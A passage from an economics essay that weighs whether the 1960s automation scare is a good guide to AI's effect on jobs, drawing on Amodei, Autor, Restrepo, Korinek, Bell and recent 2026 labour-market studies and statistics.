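In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that workers adjusted to earlier machines much as Autor describes, but he would "bet pretty strongly" against the same happening with AI. He first forecast in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has an obvious interest in people believing his products are powerful, and Restrepo has disclosed that he advises Anthropic on economics, but their arguments can be judged separately from those interests.

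Speed is the weaker reason for thinking that AI breaks the comparison with 1960s automation, though it is the one people mention most. Amodei himself says that fast change makes the transition more painful but doesn't prevent an eventual recovery. The Triple Revolution committee also thought change had become too fast in the 1960s.

Amodei's argument about the breadth of AI's abilities is new. He calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", whereas earlier machines could do only a small part of what people can do. Displaced workers could therefore move to other work, as when farm hands learned factory jobs. Someone who cannot find a first job in finance might now try consulting or law, which require similar abilities, but AI is improving at all three together. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that normally appear when old ones vanish.

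He adds that the gaps in AI's abilities don't last. After every release, AI companies look for tasks their model failed at, collect examples of them, and train the next model on those examples. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Many people thought this limitation was permanent, but developers soon fixed it. This challenges Autor, because complementarity protects workers only while the gap lasts. The argument is most convincing where developers can collect examples and score the answers, which brings back Peake's distinction.

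Amodei's remaining reason is that AI is advancing from low ability to high, so the people it displaces may be those who find retraining hardest. My only reservation is that programmers, who are not low-ability workers, were among the first exposed.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the appeal to history itself. He argues that people facing uncertainty reach for an episode whose ending they know, and that the effect is "comforting and to that degree also misleading". His examples are the defeat of fascism, the nuclear arms race and above all the Manhattan Project, and he does not discuss jobs. The automation scare fits his description, since everyone who cites it knows how it ended. But a comforting comparison can still be accurate, and writers on automation also use grim ones, such as the horses that tractors replaced. Tooze's argument is a reason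 to ask why a writer chose the 1960s, but he offers no evidence about how AI will affect wages.

### Comparative advantage when machines are cheap

Herbert Simon responded to the prospect of very capable machines with an argument from comparative advantage, which people still make. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version in which AI is to people as people are to ants, yet might still gain from trading with people.

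Much depends on the price of machine time. In one example, a machine can write 100 reports or cook 40 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook four meals. The machine is 100 times as fast as the person at writing reports but only 10 times as fast at cooking meals.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports or 40 meals an hour, and a person can cook four meals an hour. If machines are scarce and a report sells for $5, an hour of machine time is worth $500, so the owner will use the machine for cooking only if meals sell for more than $12.50 each. Leaving aside ingredients, a person can then earn up to $50 an hour as a cook. If instead anyone can copy the machine and run it for $10 an hour, a machine-made meal costs 25 cents, and a cook can earn at most $1 an hour.

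| | Machines scarce | Machines copied for $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $5 | $0.10 |
| Highest price a cook can charge for a meal | $12.50 | $0.25 |
| Most a cook can earn in an hour | $50 | $1 |
| Meals that an hour's pay buys | 4 | 4 |
| Reports that an hour's pay buys | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of cooking needed to pay $1,000 in rent | 20 | 1,000 |

The cook has work in both cases, so the reply holds for employment, but it holds for wages only while machines are scarce. The fall in the cook's wage is less harmful than it looks if machines make everything the cook buys, because $1 then buys as many meals and reports as $50 did. This does not apply to rent, because making more machines does not create more land.

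Restrepo proves a general version of this. If computing and human skill are the only scarce things, workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AGI, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. That guarantee weakens if the zone has to compete with the machines for land or energy. It also compares wages only with those in an economy without computing, so it does not rule out a fall from higher wages that workers might reach along the way. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which would make food harder to afford because producing it takes a lot of energy.

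Even jobs are protected only under certain conditions. Any minimum wage above $1 would make the cook's job illegal, a problem Yale Brozen would have recognised. Amodei points out that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, the small costs of hiring and supervising someone could exceed what that person adds. Korinek and Juelfs object that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and leaves out whether they will earn enough to stay alive.

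### Human preference, physical work and the law

Some customers want a person to do certain jobs. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think such jobs could keep wages up, but only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do better work, and have enough income to pay for human work. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would let wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

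Amodei is less sure of himself on this reply than on the others. He notes that many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, got better support from Anthropic's model than from her care providers. He doubts that the human touch can provide work for nearly everyone. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a machine's lack of human touch, and asks who would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked that touch. That is persuasive about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so about a wedding, a football match or a confession, where the person is part of what the customer wants and no amount of computing is a substitute. Nobody knows how much of their income people would spend on such things.

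Physical work is a larger obstacle for now. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely mental work, so AI without capable robots would leave most jobs with a part that only people can do. That share is far below the level of automation at which wages plunged in his simulation. He expects heavy investment in overcoming this obstacle, because automating physical work becomes more valuable once the mental part is cheap. Amodei thinks AI will speed up the design of robots and then control them, so the need for physical work will protect jobs only for a short time. Neither says when robots could do a plumber's job.

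Laws and professional rules also slow AI adoption. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities reach some threshold. AI has advanced furthest in software engineering, which has very few regulatory barriers, so most other professions should be better protected. Peake's point about grading also suggests that programming is a poor model for most jobs, because its output is unusually easy to check. But Neely warns that legal drafting, financial models and compliance checks are closer to programming than most people in those professions would like.

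### Which of the 1960s arguments would survive

Silberman's argument that machines spread slowly would still hold, at least for a while. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the work it could do. Martha Gimbel's group at Yale has found a minimal effect on the labour market so far, according to an interview with her in Charter, though the group does not claim to know the future. Amodei agrees that adoption takes time, which is why his forecast runs to five years. He expects start-ups to help slow firms adopt AI or put them out of business. Slow adoption does not show that jobs are safe, because it can postpone their loss.

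General-purpose AI would weaken the demand explanation most. Solow, Bell and the Commission could recommend more spending because employers who wanted to produce more had to hire more people. If machines could do any job more cheaply than people, including newly created jobs, employers would meet extra demand by running more machines. It would still be true, as the Commission said, that technology eliminates jobs, not work, but machines would do that work instead of people.

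This would not prove the Triple Revolution committee right about the economy. The committee expected production to fall because displaced workers would have little to spend. Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy to think that an economy needs people to earn and spend wages. Owners of capital can spend too, governments can pay benefits, and firms could even build machines to supply other machines. Output could therefore boom while wages collapsed, a danger the committee did not foresee.

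Simon's argument would still hold for employment but not for pay, because he assumed that computer time would stay scarce. Ludwig objects that evidence about limited automation cannot settle an argument about full automation. This objection is much stronger against people who cite the 1960s today than against Silberman, who was writing about the machines of his own time. It is weaker if AI remains largely confined to mental work, because most jobs would then still need people and extra spending would still create work for them.

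## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Why the scare ended

The fall in unemployment after 1964 is the best-known test of more spending as the 1960s remedy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average rate at 5.7 per cent in 1963, 5.2 per cent in 1964, 4.5 per cent in 1965 and 3.8 per cent in 1966.

The American Interest credits "LBJ's war" with the fall in unemployment, but the timing fits the tax cut better. President Johnson signed the tax cut in February 1964, and it was worth about $11 billion a year once fully in force, a little under 2 per cent of national output. Defence spending fell slightly in the year to June 1965, and the large troop deployments to Vietnam began only that summer. By July unemployment was already down to 4.4 per cent, so about two-thirds of the fall came before the war could have had much effect. The war probably explains much of the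 rest, including the later drop to 3.4 per cent.

The draft also lowered unemployment, by taking young men out of the civilian labour force. The armed forces grew by about 440,000 in the year to June 1966. Even if all of those men would otherwise have been unemployed, the 1966 rate would have been only about 4.3 per cent instead of 3.8. Counting men who stayed in college to avoid the draft would raise it a little more.

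Silberman was right that computers were spreading slowly. The American Interest reports that there were about 16,000 in the mid-1960s, or one for roughly every 4,000 workers. General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961, but few manufacturers followed, because the machine was costly and unproven and labour was plentiful. This slow spread helps explain why automation had not caused the unemployment of 1961, but it cannot explain why unemployment then fell, because firms had more computers in 1966 than in 1961.

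A recovery driven by demand shows that most of the people out of work in 1963 were employable. It is weaker evidence about technology, since unemployment can be low either because machines are spreading slowly or because spending is growing fast enough to re-employ the people they displace. Productivity growth helps distinguish the two cases. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) puts it at roughly 3 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973. That is fast by American standards, so the boom of the 1960s absorbed a fair amount of technical change.

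The late 1990s are a second example. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank partly funded by trade unions, notes that the internet arrived and productivity growth rose sharply, yet unemployment fell far enough to produce healthy wage growth. EPI found no serious wave of worry about technology from those years. In the mid-2010s, by contrast, people blamed hiring software for long-term unemployment because it rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Long-term unemployment then fell even faster than overall unemployment, though employers still had the software.

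In all these cases firms had to hire people to produce more. Hours worked are therefore the figure to watch in the next boom. If spending and output rise strongly but hours do not, while many people still want work, the remedy of Solow, Bell and the Automation Commission no longer works.

### Who lost

The pessimists had also predicted that people with little schooling would suffer most. Autor's 2015 essay compares how the mix of American jobs changed in two periods. Between 1940 and 1980, farm work shrank while professional, managerial and clerical work grew, so the workforce as a whole moved into better jobs. Between 1980 and 2010, factory and clerical work shrank, and growth was concentrated at the two ends, in professional and managerial work and in low-paid services such as cleaning and personal care. Economists call this pattern polarization. Middle-skill occupations fell from 60 per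 cent of employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012.

Seligman and his allies were thus half right. Computers did the most damage to routine, middle-wage jobs. Much of the low-paid work open to unskilled people was unaffected, but people who could no longer find factory jobs had to compete for it.

Akst reported that men's median earnings fell between 1969 and 2009, which suggests how badly this went, especially for men who had not finished high school. The calculation includes men with no earnings, so it counts those who had stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. It probably exaggerates the fall for any given kind of worker, because far fewer men left school early in 2009 than in 1969, and those who did were more disadvantaged to begin with.

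The American Interest argues that the worst mistake of the 1960s was to stop talking about automation. The debate ended suddenly around 1966, and automation began to take a heavy toll on industry after the recession of 1973–74. Manufacturing output kept rising while manufacturing's share of jobs shrank, and from 2000 the number of factory jobs fell as well. This pattern resembles what the Triple Revolution committee predicted for the whole economy. But some economists attribute most of the lost factory jobs to trade and outsourcing.

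Baker and EPI dispute the cause more fundamentally. Baker points out that 3 per cent productivity growth brought broadly shared gains between 1947 and 1973, and credits the institutions of the time. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, against just over 6 per cent now. The minimum wage rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, when unemployment was still under 4 per cent. This counts against Yale Brozen's claim that the minimum wage caused youth unemployment. Baker calculates that the minimum wage would now be close to $28 an hour if it had kept pace since. That is more than the median American worker earns, so the 1960s are a poor guide to how such a minimum would affect jobs.

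EPI traces the disagreement to two models of the labour market. In a competitive market, supply and demand set wages, so economists who see the pay of less-educated workers fall behind will infer that technology reduced demand for those workers. If changing jobs is hard, employers have some power to set pay, and weaker unions or a lower minimum wage can hold pay down without any change in technology. EPI thinks the second model is closer to the truth, and that few economists would now blame technology alone for the rise in inequality.

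Other countries bought much the same machines, so comparing them with the United States can test this. Baker notes that Canada, with a similar economy and culture, has had nothing like the American decline in union membership. This is good evidence that technology did not destroy American unions. Showing how much pay the unions would have preserved would require comparing wages industry by industry. The two explanations are also more compatible than their supporters suggest, because technology can determine which jobs grow while bargaining power determines what they pay.

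A union's bargaining power, however, depends on the employer's need for its members. If machines could do the same work for $1 an hour, a strike would hurt the employer much less. The unions of the 1950s never faced that kind of competition. EPI concedes that AI could break the pattern, though it had seen no evidence of this yet.

### Today's figures and those of 1965

Bell used productivity growth to test whether technological change was accelerating. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is below the postwar rate of about 3 per cent, so Bell would have found no sharp break. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualized rate for that quarter alone, with only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. The 3.6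 per cent rate is almost the same as the one the Triple Revolution committee emphasized, but the committee's rate covered three years. Bell's test can miss a change that has just begun, because productivity rises only after firms have put a technology to use.

Silberman asked whether any major industry had a fully automated process. Current surveys don't count such processes, but they suggest most firms use AI lightly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7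 per cent.

Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes something closer to what Silberman was looking for. Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did then. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of the job he had there as a junior in the 1990s. It could not do the chairman's job, which consists mostly of meetings, briefings and testimony. No White House has tried this, so his estimates are informed judgement. Because some staff would remain, the office would not meet Silberman's test of full automation even after losing most of its jobs, which makes the test too strict to serve as an early warning.

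How many firms use AI depends on who is counting:

- Census Bureau figures quoted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show use among all American businesses rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.
- The rate was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services.
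- More than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, whose customers are probably keener on AI than most.

The Census Bureau has also asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that, in the survey that ended in February 2026, 2.3 per cent of firms reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change. These are shares of firms, not jobs, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh many small gains. A firm that loses customers to a rival with better AI also may not attribute its losses to AI.

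*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives the most alarming recent estimate: there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if employment had followed its 2005–19 path. That path leads to about 33.4 million jobs, but there are only 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say firms are failing to hire people rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

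The number of missing jobs is the gap between actual employment and a projected line, so it depends heavily on the line chosen. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the steady growth of 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019 and found about twice as many missing. Levanon's group of industries seems to be somewhat larger, but that explains only part of the difference. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a sequence in which firms cut surplus staff in 2023, found they could manage with fewer, and only later turned to AI. This fits the timing better than AI alone does, because AI could do little office work unaided in April 2023.

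RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It is a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). But its method is simple enough for others to check.

Stanford's study has a better comparison group. In the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations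 where AI substitutes for human tasks. Where AI mainly helps people do their work, employment was flat or rising.

The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that the results became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model once the researchers allowed for each firm's overall hiring. This weakens the study's most useful defence, since the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a 16 per cent decline after allowing for firms' overall hiring. The researchers call their findings descriptive indicators, not causal estimates.

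Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase over time.

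Both studies could be right. Fairlie and Wu counted all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a loss confined to exposed occupations would look smaller in their results. Employment figures also include graduates who wanted to be programmers but work in cafés. Part of the trouble may predate AI, since a Cleveland Fed study summarized by All4Ed (2026) found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades. Hiring records from nearly all employers would help settle the matter if researchers could compare firms that over-hired equally in 2021 but adopted AI at different speeds.

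National unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. It was the same when the Automation Commission was finishing its report, but low unemployment is now much weaker evidence of a healthy demand for labour. In 1966 the labour force was growing by almost 2 per cent a year and employers were hiring quickly. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, and unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year, or 0.6 per cent of about 170 million. With the labour force shrinking at that rate, Bell's arithmetic implies that output has to grow by only about 1.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, against more than 4 per cent in his day.

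The people at risk have changed too. In 1965 people worried about workers with eight years of schooling, and the boom helped those workers most. People now worry about graduates and office workers. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total, and that major sectors have often shrunk while the wider labour market stayed healthy. It is unusual, though, for these sectors to lose jobs.

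### How much speed demand could absorb

The table applies Bell's arithmetic for keeping unemployment steady, with the Commission's allowance for shorter hours, to faster automation. The last column shows how many jobs would be lost in a year if output did not grow, starting from Baker's round figure of 150 million.

| Productivity growth per year | Output growth needed with a constant labour force and hours | Output growth needed with 1960s trends in both | Jobs lost in a year if output stood still |
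|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 4.5% | 4.4 million |
| 6% | 6% | 7.5% | 8.5 million |
| 10% | 10% | 11.5% | 13.6 million |

The United States has achieved the growth rate in the first row. Output grew by about 4.5 per cent a year over the 1960s. It grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1966, but the economy started that period with idle workers and factories, and inflation followed. No decade since 1950 has averaged 6 per cent. Output has grown by more than 10 per cent in a year only during the recovery from the Depression and during the mobilization for the Second World War, when the government bought a large share of output.

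This record is less discouraging than it looks, because it reflects limits on what the economy could produce as well as on what people would buy. Total spending in dollars grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 1970s. Output could not keep up, so most of the increase went into higher prices. If productivity had been growing by 10 per cent a year, similar growth in spending could have gone mostly into more goods, with little inflation. Japan's economy grew by more than 9 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, with unemployment under 2 per cent throughout the 1960s, although Japan was catching up with richer countries and had plenty of farm workers to move into factories.

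Demand can therefore keep up with fast productivity growth, but the government and the Federal Reserve would have to raise spending much faster than they usually do, and get the money to people who would spend it. Workers would also have to change occupations quickly. If productivity grew by 10 per cent a year, one job in eleven would become unnecessary each year, and retraining a programmer as a nurse takes more than a year.

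Shorter working hours could prevent some job losses, as Baker argues. If productivity grew by 6 per cent a year but output by only 4 per cent, a 40-hour week would have to fall to about 33 hours after ten years to keep a constant labour force employed. If productivity grew by 10 per cent instead, the week would have to fall to about 23 hours. Output per worker would still grow by 4 per cent a year, so people could work less and earn more, provided that employers passed on the gains.

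No current data come close to the lower rows of the table. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and Baker thinks even 3 per cent a year for a decade would be very impressive. Economists should worry about speed if productivity growth stays well above 3 per cent for several years while output fails to keep pace. Even then, the arithmetic depends on people, not machines, doing the new work.
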